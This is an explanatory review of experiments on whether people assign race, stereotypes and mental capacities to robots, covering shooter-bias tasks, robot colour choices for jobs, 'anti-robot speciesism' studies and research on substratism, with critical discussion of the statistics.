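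The races that participants later assigned to the robots give this some support. In Experiment A, 47% called the dark robot Black or African American. In Experiment B, only 28% did, while the share who called the light robot white barely changed (65% and 66%). If fewer people saw the dark robot as Black, fewer would have applied a stereotype about Black people to it. But the researchers had expected the bias to persist, because an earlier study with human targets had found a strong bias against Black men even when Latino and Asian men also appeared. Perhaps a robot's race is easier to reinterpret than a person's because colour is the only clue to it.

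### An association with threat

Shooter bias does not seem to be a form of ingroup favouritism. In their fourth study, Correll and colleagues recruited 25 Black and 21 white adults in Denver, and the bias was 25 milliseconds in both groups. If people had favoured their own group, the Black participants should have been quicker to spare Black men. Nobody has shown the same for robots, since only nine participants in Experiment A were Black.

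Correll and colleagues think the task measures how strongly people associate Black men with danger, whether or not they believe the stereotype. In their third study, with 45 students, the bias was stronger in those who thought most white Americans see Black people as violent (r = .37). It was not significantly related to the students' own prejudice (r = .14). But the sample was too small to show clearly that the two correlations differ, and some students may have hidden their prejudice. The equal bias among Black and white adults is better evidence that knowing the stereotype is enough to produce the bias.

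Associating a robot with danger implies little about whether people see a mind in it. People can find a dog or a live wire dangerous without thinking it makes plans, and they can hesitate over a dark robot while believing that it feels nothing. It is also unclear whether feeling threatened would make people see more mind or less, given that the partisans who felt most threatened by the other party needed less humanness to see a mind in its members' faces. Players of the shooting game never judge what a robot can think or feel, so researchers have to ask about that separately.

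## Whether a robot's colour changes the mind people see in it

In 2013, Friederike Eyssel and Steve Loughnan asked 61 white Americans to rate a robot's agency and experience. Some rated a robot that resembled their own racial group, and the others rated one that resembled an outgroup. The researchers also measured participants' prejudice against Black people. They expected participants to see more mind in a robot that looked like them, especially if the participants were more prejudiced.

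Contrary to the first prediction, participants did not attribute significantly more mind to the ingroup robot, and the average was somewhat higher for the outgroup one. The difference between the robots did depend on participants' prejudice, which supported the second prediction. *From Human Bias to Robot Choice* cites the experiment for this interaction between skin colour and prejudice.

A simple equation shows how both results can be true:

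D = a + bP

In the equation D = a + bP, D is the extra mind that people attribute to the ingroup robot, and P is their prejudice, in standard deviations above or below the average. The average difference between the robots is a, which was zero or slightly negative. The interaction means that b is positive. If a is −0.1 and b is 0.4, people one standard deviation above the average in prejudice rate the ingroup robot 0.3 points higher, and people one standard deviation below rate it 0.5 points lower. These opposite differences nearly cancel out, so the overall average doesn't reveal either of them.

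The interaction by itself shows only that the difference in perceived mind shifted towards the ingroup robot as prejudice rose. It does not show that prejudiced participants saw more mind in the ingroup robot than in the outgroup robot. For example, if people with average prejudice rated the outgroup robot's mind 0.5 higher, even people one standard deviation above the average would still see slightly more mind in the outgroup robot.

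Group membership alone doesn't easily explain this result. All the participants were white, so if people favoured robots that looked like their own group, the ingroup robot should have scored higher overall. The less prejudiced participants, if anything, favoured the outgroup robot. Jarrett had asked whether unprejudiced Germans would still have preferred Armin, the robot with a German name, and this experiment suggests they might not have.

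However, with about 30 people rating each robot, a difference had to reach about d = 0.5 to be significant, so a modest preference for the ingroup robot remains possible. Whether any preference depends on prejudice is even less certain. Splitting the sample into more and less prejudiced halves would have left only about 15 people per robot in each half, and the gap between the robots would have had to differ between the halves by about one standard deviation to be significant.

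Self-reported prejudice is also hard to interpret, because some people with low scores have little prejudice and others don't want to admit theirs. People who hide their prejudice may also rate a dark robot generously to avoid seeming prejudiced, which would produce the interaction even if prejudice had no effect on how much mind they saw in the robot.

### Comments on very humanlike robots

Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues (2018), in *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities*, collected YouTube comments on three female-looking androids, robots built to look almost exactly like people. Bina48 looks Black, Yangyang looks Asian and Nadine looks white. For comparison, they also collected comments on videos of three famous women: the singer Beyoncé Knowles, the model Liu Wen and the actor Cameron Diaz. People commenting on a video have less reason to guess what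 a study is about than people answering a researcher's questions.

Six assistants who did not know the hypotheses marked a comment as dehumanizing if it treated the robot or woman as a sexual object, evoked a racial stereotype, or was abusive. They also judged each comment as positive, neutral or negative.

| Racial appearance | Robot | Dehumanizing comments | Woman | Dehumanizing comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
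| Black | Bina48 | 42% of 90 | Knowles | 11% of 181 |
| Asian | Yangyang | 36% of 76 | Liu | 17% of 46 |
| White | Nadine | 18% of 162 | Diaz | 13% of 122 |

Commenters dehumanized Bina48 and Yangyang about twice as often as they did Nadine. But their tone was most negative towards Bina48, averaging −0.66 on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and almost the same towards Yangyang (−0.37) and Nadine (−0.38). Some people wrote cheerfully about Yangyang while also making crude sexual remarks, so a comment could be dehumanizing without being hostile.

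Part of the difference between the robots may arise because comments that evoked a racial stereotype counted as dehumanizing, and people have more opportunity to make such comments about a robot that looks Black or Asian. Strait and colleagues combined sexual, racist and abusive remarks into one score, so readers cannot tell from the percentages how much each kind contributed.

The study also used only one robot for each racial appearance. Bina48 was the only Black android the researchers knew of, and they could not change its skin tone while keeping everything else the same. Viewers may have disliked something other than its skin tone, such as how it moved or what happened in its video. The comments on the women show how much the choice of example can matter. Knowles, who is Black, received the smallest share of dehumanizing comments, perhaps because many viewers were fans. Strait and colleagues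 acknowledge that celebrities may attract kinder comments than other women would.

Strait and colleagues conclude that people dehumanize robots more readily than humans, and report significant differences for all three pairs. The differences are clear for the Black and Asian pairs, but the difference between Nadine and Diaz, 18% to 13%, would not be significant in an ordinary comparison of two proportions (p of about .25).

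YouTube comments are useful evidence of what some people will write about a robot without prompting, but much weaker evidence of what most viewers think, since each robot video had fewer than one comment per thousand views. Commenters also read and imitate one another, and one crude joke can prompt several more. The statistical tests treated every comment as independent, so the results look more certain than they are.

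It is even harder to tell from these comments whether people see a mind in a robot. Strait and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, no one can dehumanize a machine, because it was never human. They argue that people automatically treat machines as human to some extent and can then deny them that status. But someone can insult a robot's appearance without having any opinion on whether it thinks or feels. A threat may even make more sense if the person making it imagines the robot could be afraid.

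### Robots stereotyped as robots

Most social robots look far less human than Bina48, and people may apply racial stereotypes to them less readily. *A Kind Apart* (Banks and Koban, 2022) examined how far people apply human race and sex stereotypes to a humanoid robot. Scientific American reports that dark or light skin tones and stereotypically male or female traits had "scant influence" on how participants stereotyped it. Participants seemed instead to place it in a single category, nonhuman agents.

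This could explain why Eyssel and Loughnan found no overall effect of colour. If people first notice that something is a robot, their beliefs about robots may determine most of what they think about its mind, so its colour would have little effect.

People can assign a race to a robot without using that race to judge it. In the shooting-task experiments, many participants called the dark robot Black when offered a list of races. Banks and Koban's result suggests that people can apply this label without applying the stereotypes associated with it. Ogunyale and colleagues found that people identified the emotions acted out by a black and a white robot about equally well, though people can recognize a happy gesture without believing that the robot is happy.

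Colour seems to affect some reactions to machinelike robots. Pacific Standard's *Racism May Extend to Robots* describes a study in which 251 people imagined encountering a robot that was black, yellow or a neutral colour. They were more likely to say they would move away from the black one, even though it was clearly mechanical. As in the shooting task, this could reflect an association with danger rather than a judgment about the robot's mind.

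### Choosing a robot for a job

In *From Human Bias to Robot Choice*, He, Zhang and Barfield report a larger set of experiments on how people use a robot's colour when making practical decisions. The two experiments included 1,038 Americans, divided about equally among Asian, Black, Latino and white participants. Each person chose a robot for a construction site, a hospital, home tutoring and a sports field. The six robots in each line-up differed only in colour. Four had skin tones taken from photographs of human faces, and the other two were silver and teal.

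The first experiment had 421 participants and showed the workplaces without any people in them. The table gives the percentage who chose each colour.

| Job | Light | Medium | Brown | Dark | Silver or teal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 8.8 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 19.0 | 52.5 |
| Sports | 8.1 | 8.1 | 15.2 | 20.0 | 48.7 |
| Tutoring | 23.5 | 9.3 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 55.1 |
| Hospital | 27.9 | 15.0 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 45.1 |

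About half of all choices were silver or teal, compared with the third expected if people chose at random. But when people chose a skin tone, the job made a large difference to which one. For the hospital, they chose the light robot more than six times as often as the dark one, and slightly more often than either silver or teal. For construction, they chose the dark robot about twice as often as the light one.

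The researchers connect these choices with stereotypes that link Latinos to manual labour, white people to professional work, Asians to academic ability and Black people to sport. The choices only partly match those stereotypes, since the most popular skin tone was dark rather than brown for construction, and light rather than medium for tutoring. The results fit a broad division between light robots for care and teaching and dark robots for physical work better than they fit four separate racial stereotypes.

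The experiment also provides little evidence that people favour robots that look like themselves. The next table averages the published figures over the four jobs and pairs each group of participants with the skin tone the researchers associate with it.

| Participants | Matching colour | Chosen by this group | Chosen by all participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | Medium | 9.2% | 10.1% |
| Black | Dark | 16.2% | 12.5% |
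| Latino | Brown | 9.7% | 10.1% |
| White | Light | 15.2% | 17.1% |

Only Black participants chose the colour that matched their own more often than average, and white participants chose the dark robot just as often as Black participants did (16.7%). White participants may have avoided the light robot so as not to seem prejudiced. Whether or not that is the reason, a general preference for one's own group would have produced higher figures in all four rows.

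In the second experiment, 617 other people saw the same workplaces with a human worker in the picture. Half of the workers fitted a stereotype, such as a Latino builder or a Black athlete. Participants chose the robot that matched the worker's skin tone 19.2% of the time when the worker fitted the stereotype and 6.9% when the worker did not. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers give an odds ratio of 5.93. The sixfold figure in Scientific American comes from this ratio, which compares the odds of a match for workers who fitted the stereotype and workers who did not. It does not compare people who saw a worker with people who saw none.

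Most of this gap existed before anyone saw a worker. In the first experiment, people chose the colours that would match the stereotypical workers 17.3% of the time on average, because light robots were already popular for hospitals and dark ones for sport. They chose the colours that would match the other pairings 7 or 8% of the time. Seeing a stereotypical worker therefore seems to have raised the share of matching choices by only about two percentage points on average. The effect may have been larger for some jobs, and the researchers describe clear shifts for tutoring and sport.

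People can choose a robot for a job without judging its mind. Someone might send a dark robot to a building site because they think of Black people as strong, or because they think the paint will hide dirt. Neither reason requires them to believe that the robot plans or feels differently from a light one. Even if every choice reflected a racial stereotype, the experiments would show how people assign roles to robots, but not what they think about the robots' minds.

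### The reasons people gave

Participants also explained each choice in their own words. He, Zhang and Barfield (2026), in *Why That Robot?*, sorted 4,146 of these answers by their main reason, mostly with Google's Gemini model. On a test set of 100 answers, 83% of the model's categories matched those the human coders had settled on. Two of those coders had agreed with each other 78% of the time.

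In 52% of the answers, people gave a practical reason, such as that a brown robot would show less dirt on a building site or that a white one looked cleaner in a hospital. Another 22% concerned how the robot would make people feel, and 14.5% expressed a personal taste or gave no real reason. About 10% were based on the idea that a robot should look like a machine. People explained the choice by social identity in only 48 answers (1.2%), for example by remarking that most athletes are Black.

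He and colleagues interpret many of the practical reasons as rationalizations, where a stereotype influences the choice and the person then finds an acceptable reason for it. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the pattern of answers and did not measure motives. The reasons people give for a choice are often incomplete, and few participants in a paid survey would volunteer a racial stereotype.

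But the practical reasons could also be true. He and colleagues cite research in which people associate dark products with durability and light ones with cleanliness or ease of use. Buyers make these associations with suitcases and refrigerators, which have no race. Silver and teal don't settle the question, because neither gives people a choice between a dark and a light version of a colour that no human has. The practical explanation would be much better supported if people also preferred navy robots for construction and pale green ones for hospitals.

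Among participants who chose a robot matching their own skin tone, White and Asian participants often gave emotional reasons, such as finding the robot calming, while Black participants gave practical reasons 75% of the time. He and colleagues suggest that racism has removed the association between dark skin and warmth, so people rely on competence instead. A simpler explanation is that people mostly chose dark robots for construction and sport, where practical reasons were common whatever the robot's colour. Participants of every race gave mainly practical reasons for choosing the darker robots.

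The effect of the robot's shape is better evidence that some people saw the colours as racial. Each participant saw robots at one of five levels of human likeness. The share of answers categorised as saying that a robot should look neutral and not have a human skin tone was 2.5% at the lowest level and 10.6% at the highest. These answers are close to the evidence Sparrow had suggested looking for, which was mentions of race when people describe robots in their own words. The line-up may have encouraged them, though, since four of the six robots differed only in skin tone.

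The robot's shape had no significant effect on the colours people chose. In their discussion, the researchers describe stronger preferences for light robots at moderate levels of human likeness, particularly in the hospital, where about 42% chose the light robot at the middle level. With five shapes, six colours and four jobs to compare, a few high percentages would be likely by chance.

### Sparrow and Obadia on whether robots have a race

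Sparrow thinks that people do give robots a race, and starts the argument with what a robot's body represents. Sparrow points out that people understand a robot seal as a mechanical version of a seal because its body represents that animal. Many humanoid robots represent a type of person in the same way. A sex robot, for example, usually represents a woman, though no particular one. If a robot's body can suggest a sex, it can presumably suggest a race too.

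Sparrow (2019), in *Robotics has a race problem*, argues that designers face a difficult choice. Most social robots have white surfaces, so people probably see them as white, which exposes their makers to accusations of racism. But if companies made robots that people saw as Black, Brown or Asian, they would risk associating those groups with servants. *Stereotypical nationality representations in HRI* describes Sparrow's alternatives of using colours that match no race, such as blue or green, or making robots less humanlike. The popularity of silver and teal suggests that many people would accept the colour option.

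Lionel Obadia, an anthropologist at the University of Lyon 2, doubts that race matters much when people meet real robots. Obadia has observed such meetings in Europe and Asia and told Scientific American that race did not emerge as a significant factor. Obadia objects that the experiments mostly used pictures and online questionnaires, and that the debate relies on American ideas about race that may not apply elsewhere.

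The objection fits much of the evidence. Eyssel and Loughnan's participants were American, as were those who chose robots for the four workplaces. The YouTube commenters could have lived anywhere, but they wrote in English and saw the androids only on a screen. None of these people had to share a room with the robot or rely on its help, and they could judge little besides appearance from a picture. Someone who works with a robot for a week learns how it behaves, and may then care much less about its colour.

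Fieldwork has a different weakness. Sparrow describes a well-known photographic database of humanoid robots as "a wall of white". If nearly all the robots people meet are white, an observer has few chances to see whether people would treat a darker one differently. People may also keep racial reactions to themselves in public. Obadia's observations suggest that people rarely bring up race openly around today's robots, but can't rule out an effect of colour.

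People who agree that robots can have a race may still disagree about a particular robot's race. Tesla's Optimus has a mostly white body and a black head. Some critics thought its design evoked blackface, while Sparrow reads the robot as white. Obadia suspects that too much attention to race can distort how people see a robot's colour. An experimenter who paints a robot brown therefore cannot assume that everyone sees it as a member of the same human group, or of any human group.

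## Robots described as identical to humans, and the preference for biological beings

People disagree about which race a robot's colour suggests, but nobody counts a robot as human. If being human is the group membership that matters most when people judge machines, every robot is an outsider, whatever its name, team or colour. Studies of ordinary robots can't test this idea well, because these robots differ from people in many ways besides group membership, and someone who sees less of a mind in them may be right.

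In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) tried to remove other differences between humans and robots. In four of their six studies, they showed people a photograph of a person and said it showed either a human or a robot that looks just like one. The word "speciesism" comes from debates about animals, where it means giving beings different moral worth because of their species. The researchers apply it to robots, even though robots are not a species, because they argue that people treat robots worse for not belonging to ours.

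### One photograph, two labels

De Freitas and colleagues first interviewed people, most of whom preferred humans to imaginary robots that were indistinguishable from them. Many eventually gave biology as the reason, and said that robots would lack consciousness, a soul, empathy or the ability to find meaning in things. The researchers then asked 98 people to rate how tangible various qualities were, and focused on those rated least tangible, including consciousness and having a soul. They expected people to deny robots these qualities most readily because nobody can easily check whether a robot has them.

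In Study 1, 204 participants watched a video of a very realistic robot head, to make the later claim that a person was a robot more believable. Each then saw a real robot, a person labelled as human, or a person labelled as an advanced robot, and reported how uneasy they would feel around that robot or person. In Study 2, 301 people judged a pharmacy employee. Some saw a photograph of a woman, some saw the same photograph but were told she was a robot, and some saw Erica, a real android. Studies 3 and 5 left out the visibly artificial robot. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 10.

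| Study and measure | Human | Same photograph, called a robot | Visibly artificial robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: comfort | 7.01 | 5.67 | 4.30 |
| 2: comfort shopping there | 9.11 | 5.35 | 3.92 |
| 2: consciousness and a soul | 8.60 | 1.68 | 0.90 |
| 3: evaluation of service | 6.83 | 5.27 | – |
| 3: consciousness, soul, empathy and meaning | 7.01 | 1.72 | – |
| 5: evaluation of service | 6.44 | 5.67 | – |

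In Study 2, calling the woman a robot lowered her score for consciousness and a soul by 6.92 points (d = 2.95), while the difference between her photograph and Erica's accounted for only 0.78 points. In the French experiment on robots from different countries, appearance mattered far more than the label. But people can only guess what a robot is like from its country, whereas they learn from the word "robot" what kind of thing they are looking at.

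Study 2 also gave participants little reason to think that the robot had a humanlike mind. The researchers described it as advanced and said it could help customers, answer questions and work as a cashier, all of which a machine might do without feeling anything. A score of 1.68 for a robot with a perfect face is therefore unsurprising, and it fits the earlier survey, in which people credited AI systems with hardly any experience.

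Participants in Study 3 read a stronger description, in which the robots would be indistinguishable from humans in every way, pass as human in long conversations and do everything human employees do at work. The robots' score for consciousness and related qualities barely changed, at 1.72. But the details still concerned looks, movement, conversation and work. Two things can seem identical to people and yet differ inside, so participants could accept the whole description and still think that the robots felt nothing.

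### Belief about biology

De Freitas and colleagues also used Study 3 to investigate why people deny robots these qualities. The 201 participants rated the employee's service, then how much they saw her as a living organism and a biological being, and then her consciousness, soul, empathy and ability to experience meaning. The researchers proposed that the robot label makes people think of her as non-biological, which leads them to deny her a mind and, as a result, to expect worse service.

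They tested the chain with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. It divides the total effect of the label into a direct part and an indirect part:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

−1.56 = 0.19 − 1.75

The robot label lowered service ratings by 1.56 points. Among people who gave the same answers about biology and mind, the label no longer lowered ratings, and the remaining difference of 0.19 points was not significant. The path through both beliefs in sequence accounted for 1.07 of the 1.75 points of indirect effect, and the rest passed through only one belief. The 95% confidence interval for the path through both beliefs runs from 0.03 to 2.33 points, so this path could explain almost none of the penalty or an effect larger than the entire penalty.

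The larger problem is that asking whether a robot is a biological being nearly repeats the label. People who rated the robot lower purely out of loyalty to humans would still say it was not biological, because it isn't, and the analysis could produce much the same result. Because the researchers varied only the label, the statistics can't show that belief about biology caused the lower ratings. Their Study 4 comes closer to testing a cause, since people who heard arguments that robots could be conscious became more comfortable with robots, but it changed beliefs about minds and did not test beliefs about biology.

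Participants also gave the human an oddly low rating, 7.62 out of 10, for being a living, biological being. Some may have suspected a trick or answered carelessly, either of which would have made the difference between human and robot look smaller than it was.

### A prejudice or a theory

De Freitas and colleagues interpret their results as bias because people deny a mind to something that seems just like a human, but someone can do that without favouring humans. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes two scientific positions. Computational functionalism is the view that consciousness arises from the right kind of computation, whatever carries it out. Biological naturalism is the view that only the right kind of biological system can be conscious, which rules out computer chips. A biological naturalist in Study 3 should rate the human high on consciousness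 and the robot zero because of the same belief about biology that De Freitas and colleagues treat as the cause of the bias.

Many specialists think this theory is wrong. In the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 66 experts gave a median probability of 90% that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. Some argued that the brain is special because of how it functions rather than what it is made of, and called the opposite view parochial. Others were less sure because experience might require a biological substrate. But people can sincerely hold a minority view, and the experts were estimating only whether any digital mind is possible. Someone could share their 90% estimate and still doubt that a particular robot in a pharmacy has a mind.

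The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober give a reason for such doubt that does not depend on biology. They argue that if we met aliens who behaved in sophisticated ways, we should assume they were conscious, since it would be implausibly lucky for humans to be conscious while similar beings elsewhere were not. But they argue that this assumption does not hold for things designed to imitate the outward signs of consciousness. Engineers who build a robot to pass as human are aiming for humanlike conversation, and they could perhaps achieve it without producing any feelings. The robots in Study 3 fit this description well.

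Ordinary people seem to reason in a similar way. In *On the Matter of Robot Minds* (McLaughlin and Rose, 2018), participants read about Jane, a two-week-old baby, and Jane-R, a robot made of silicon and steel that nobody could tell apart from Jane by watching them. Jane-R cries if someone pinches her and needs her nappy changed. Other pairs matched a koala, a praying mantis and a Venus flytrap with robot versions. For each pair, participants judged whether both members would feel pain, an itch, warmth and pressure.

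The 81 people in the first study's final sample attributed sensations much more readily to the living things than to the robots (partial η² = .757). They also tended to attribute more sensation to the Venus flytrap than to the robot baby, though McLaughlin and Rose describe this as a trend and did not test it separately. A belief that feelings depend on living material can explain this trend, but loyalty to humans cannot, because a flytrap is not human and behaves much less like a person than Jane-R does.

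The order of the questions may have exaggerated the difference. Participants always judged the robot first and its living twin immediately afterwards, having just read how differently the two were made. Still, a second study with 170 people gives some evidence that the answers were more than unreflective reactions. It included the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People who passed tended to be less willing to attribute feelings to the robots, though the effect was small (partial η² = .017). If the answers came from unthinking prejudice, we might expect more reflective people to show less of it. But people can use careful reasoning to defend a view they already hold, and those who pass the test may differ in other ways, such as how much science they have studied.

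McLaughlin and Rose connect their results with John Stuart Mill, who gave two grounds for believing that other people have feelings: they have bodies like his, and they behave as he does when he feels something. A perfect robot provides only the second, so someone who accepts Mill's reasoning has weaker evidence for a robot's feelings than for a stranger's, even if the two behave identically.

The photograph studies can't separate this reasoning from group bias because all the humans in them were biological and none of the robots were. To separate the two, researchers would need beings that are human but not biological, or biological but not human. The table shows how much mind each explanation predicts people will attribute to each kind of being.

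| Being | If people think minds need biology | If people favour humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | More | More |
| Animal, or alien made of living cells | More | Less |
| Human with an artificial brain | Less | More |
| Silicon robot | Less | Less |

De Freitas and colleagues compared only the first and last rows, where the predictions are the same. They propose research on robots made partly of biological material and on people with technological enhancements, which would begin to cover the rows in between. The Venus flytrap belongs in the second row and supports the biological explanation. People could also hold both attitudes, believing that minds need biology and still seeing more of a mind in a human than in an equally clever alien.

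### Who marks robots down

If the penalty on robots is a prejudice, it should be larger in people with a low opinion of robots' moral worth. De Freitas and colleagues tested this in Study 5, one of their two preregistered main studies. They adapted a questionnaire on speciesism towards animals by replacing "animals" with "robots". The 900 participants rated how much they agreed with its statements, for example that robots will always count for less than humans morally, and that people should have the right to use robots however they want. Two days later, 610 of them gave usable answers in the main part of the study.

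On average, participants rated the service 0.77 points lower when they thought the employee was a robot (d = 0.30). Among the 65% who scored above 4.4 out of 10 for speciesism, the penalty was 1.27 points. The others rated the robot 0.17 points higher than the human, but the difference was not significant. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.75 points either way for this group, so they may have rated the robot slightly lower too.

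Another group first rated the employee as a human and then learned that she was a robot. They also rated her lower, but this penalty did not depend on speciesism (p = .74). The researchers suggest that participants resented the deception regardless of what they thought of robots. That is plausible, but the link with speciesism still appeared in only one of the two comparisons that could have shown it.

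Study 5 is also limited evidence about mind attribution. Participants rated how comfortable they would feel, how likely they would be to visit the store and whether they would recommend it. Someone may prefer a human pharmacist for reasons unrelated to robots' minds, such as worrying about jobs or liking to chat. The questionnaire doesn't isolate prejudice either, because someone convinced that no robot can feel anything has good reason to agree that robots count for less and that people may use them as they like. A high score could therefore come from that belief, dislike of robots, or both.

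Researchers at several universities and the Sentience Institute, a think tank, have studied a closely related attitude called "substratism", which means giving an AI less moral weight because it is not made of biological material. In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) measured substratism with six statements and compared it with many other possible predictors of how people regard AIs, using answers from 283 Americans.

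Two outcomes are especially relevant here. One was how much mind people expected future AIs to have, averaged over thinking and feeling. The other was moral exclusion, or how far people rejected the idea that considerations such as fairness apply to AIs. The table gives standardized coefficients, which estimate how many standard deviations the outcome changes when the predictor rises by one standard deviation.

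| Predictor | Mind in future AIs | Moral exclusion of AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Substratism | −.30 | .48 |
| Identity as a science fiction fan | .30 | −.36 |
| Techno-animism | .28 | −.38 |
| Positive emotions towards AIs | .19 | −.29 |
| Global citizenship | .16 | −.16 |
| Social dominance orientation | −.10 | .02 |
| Threat to jobs, resources or safety | −.10 | .06 |
| Threat to human identity | .13 | .01 |

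Techno-animism is the belief that technology can have something like its own life or spirit. Social dominance orientation is a preference for a society in which some groups dominate others. The results in the last four rows were not significant after Pauketat and Anthis corrected for the number of tests.

The strongest coefficient is partly due to overlap between the questions. One substratism item was that artificial beings always count for less than humans morally, and one exclusion item was that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too. People who agree with the first will tend to reject the second. The link between substratism and how much mind people expect future AIs to have is more informative, but it doesn't show which comes first. People may expect little mind in AIs because they value them less, or the reverse.

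Social dominance orientation is a useful test of the group explanation because it correlates with racism, hostility to immigrants and speciesism towards animals. If people devalue AIs for similar reasons, it should also predict how they regard AIs. It hardly predicted this, and its correlation with substratism was only .16, so the two share less than 3% of their variation. Pauketat and Anthis added substratism to the analysis at a later stage, so it did not hide a larger effect of social dominance orientation. However, the participants were mostly liberal and low in social dominance orientation, and having few people with high scores can weaken a correlation.

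The weak results for threat are harder to interpret. Pauketat and Anthis entered threat and substratism at the same stage, so each coefficient measures only what that predictor adds to the other. If people who feel threatened by AI are also more substratist, threat could matter but add little beyond substratism. The measure of threat to human identity was also unreliable, because people's answers to its three questions were not very consistent (α = .50).

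### A scale for substratism

Ladak, Pauketat, Anthis, Loughnan and Wilks replaced the early questionnaire with a more carefully tested one in *Substratism*, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. They ran five preregistered studies with 2,129 people. In the first, they reduced a large pool of statements to eight and found that the answers reflected a single attitude. In the next two, they confirmed this structure in new samples and compared the scale with other attitudes. In the final two, they tested whether the scale predicted people's choices.

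People who scored higher on the substratism scale were more inclined to put humans and animals ahead of AIs in moral dilemmas and charity donations. Their scores also predicted whether they chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition. This last measure involved a small action as well as an opinion, so it is less likely than another questionnaire to repeat the scale in different words.

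The scale correlated weakly or not at all with other prejudices and their usual causes. This agrees with the earlier result for social dominance orientation and makes it less likely that the liberal sample of 2022 explains that result. The summary in EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), a conference programme, concludes that substratism has its own psychological explanations. One could be a widely shared theory about consciousness, since people can believe that silicon cannot feel whether or not they are racist.

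But a weak link with racism does not rule out ingroup favouritism, since the boys in the minimal group experiments favoured their own group without any history of prejudice against the other. Social identity theory predicts more specifically that people will devalue AIs more if they care more about belonging to humanity. The nearest measure in the 2022 survey was global citizenship, which includes a sense of responsibility for the world as a whole. If anything, people who scored higher on it were more generous to AIs. But it also measures concern for justice, so it is a poor substitute for asking people directly how much being human matters to them. People also don't always put humanity first. Fraune's students spared robot teammates at the expense of human opponents.

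Perceived threat, unlike racism, correlated with substratism in the 2026 studies, which is the best hint that group relations play a part. People who see AIs as rivals might come to value them less, which would resemble hostility between human groups. But people might equally feel more threatened by AIs because they already dislike them, or because they know more about what the systems can do.

### One person or a thousand copies

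Theories of consciousness should matter less if researchers tell participants that an AI can feel. In Ladak and colleagues' 2026 studies, participants imagined that a human or a pig had been duplicated perfectly in digital form, so that the duplicate thought, remembered, enjoyed things and suffered just as the original did. When they had to choose, they protected one biological human over about 1,000 digital ones, and one biological pig over 1,000 digital pigs. This account of the studies comes from the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, whom O'Toole (2026) quotes in *Word*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

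This looks like strong evidence of bias, because the description rules out any difference in feeling. It does so only for people who believe it, however. Let N be the number of copies that someone considers equal to one biological being, p the probability they give to the copies being able to feel, and w the moral weight they give to a copy that does feel, compared with the original. If they simply add up the expected value of the copies, then:

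N × p × w = 1

If N is 1,000, p × w must be 0.001. Someone who fully accepts the description (p = 1) gives each copy a thousandth of the original's weight, which is a very clear case of substratism. Someone who gives copies full weight (w = 1) must think there is only a 0.1% chance that the copies feel. Someone who is 99% sure that the copies don't feel would have p = 0.01 and w = 0.1. The choice shows only the product of p and w, so researchers also have to ask participants how likely they think the copies are to feel.

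Even so, doubt alone does not easily explain the size of the number. For w to equal 1, participants would have to be 99.9% certain that a claim was false after the researchers had asked them to imagine it was true. Few people hold a theory of consciousness with that much confidence, and the experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* mostly thought digital minds were possible. Many participants probably also gave the copies less weight for some other reason.

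That reason need not be loyalty to humans, because the results for pigs were about the same, and participants who cared only about their own species would have had no grounds for preferring a biological pig to a digital one. They may have valued living things in general, or thought a copy less valuable than an original, as people do with paintings. They may also have meant "a thousand" more as "very many" than as a calculated figure. Some people refuse to trade a human life for any number of digital ones, and the equation cannot represent their view.

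### When the robot's job affects its mind

If people judge whether a robot has a mind by what it is made of, its job should not affect their judgment. Someone who thinks a robot can't feel because it is made of silicon should think so whether it works in a mine or in a living room. If people's judgments change when only the robot's job changes, they must be using something other than its material to make them.

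De Freitas and colleagues tried this in Study 6, which was also preregistered. All participants read about robots that were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans, and watched a video of one introducing itself, which was actually an AI-generated avatar. One group learned nothing more. A second read that the robots wore out with age and eventually died, and a third read that people sent them into radioactive mines, where radiation damaged them and led to an early death. No group judged a human. The researchers excluded 81 people who failed a comprehension check, leaving 519.

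Participants rated how well the robots could understand that they were being harmed, grasp the meaning of wear and tear in their bodies, and reflect on their own existence. They also rated how wrong it would be to harm or exploit the robots or let them die. Both scales ran from 0 to 100.

| Description | Comprehension of harm | Moral concern |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 47.21 | 51.14 |
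| Natural wear and death | 48.58 | 49.49 |
| Dangerous work and early death | 40.05 | 35.32 |

The dangerous job lowered comprehension by 7 to 9 points (d of 0.25 to 0.30) and moral concern by 14 to 16 points (d of 0.50 to 0.57). Natural death did not significantly change either, so the mention of dying alone does not explain these drops.

The researchers explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own values. They compare it with eating meat. People who like animals but also eat them can feel better about it by deciding that the animals don't suffer much. In one earlier study, people thought kangaroos less capable of suffering when told that they were food. Similarly, people might find it easier to send robots into a deadly mine if they believe the robots don't understand what is happening to them.

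But participants may instead have inferred from the job that the robots understood less about the harm. Engineers would have little reason to give a robot built for a radioactive mine a fear of radiation, and a robot that keeps working while the radiation destroys it doesn't seem to understand the danger. The researchers also didn't measure discomfort, and the participants had neither sent the robots anywhere nor gained from their work. Repeating the study with human miners would help. If people also thought that the humans understood less about the harm, the result would be about how people regard those who do dangerous work, not about robots in particular.

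A lower opinion of the robots' minds explains less than half of the fall in moral concern. According to the mediation analysis, it accounted for about 4 of the 16 points in one comparison and 5 of the 14 in the other. Participants may have thought that if someone has to work in the mine, it should be a robot rather than a person. They could prefer humans in this way without changing their view of what the robot can understand.

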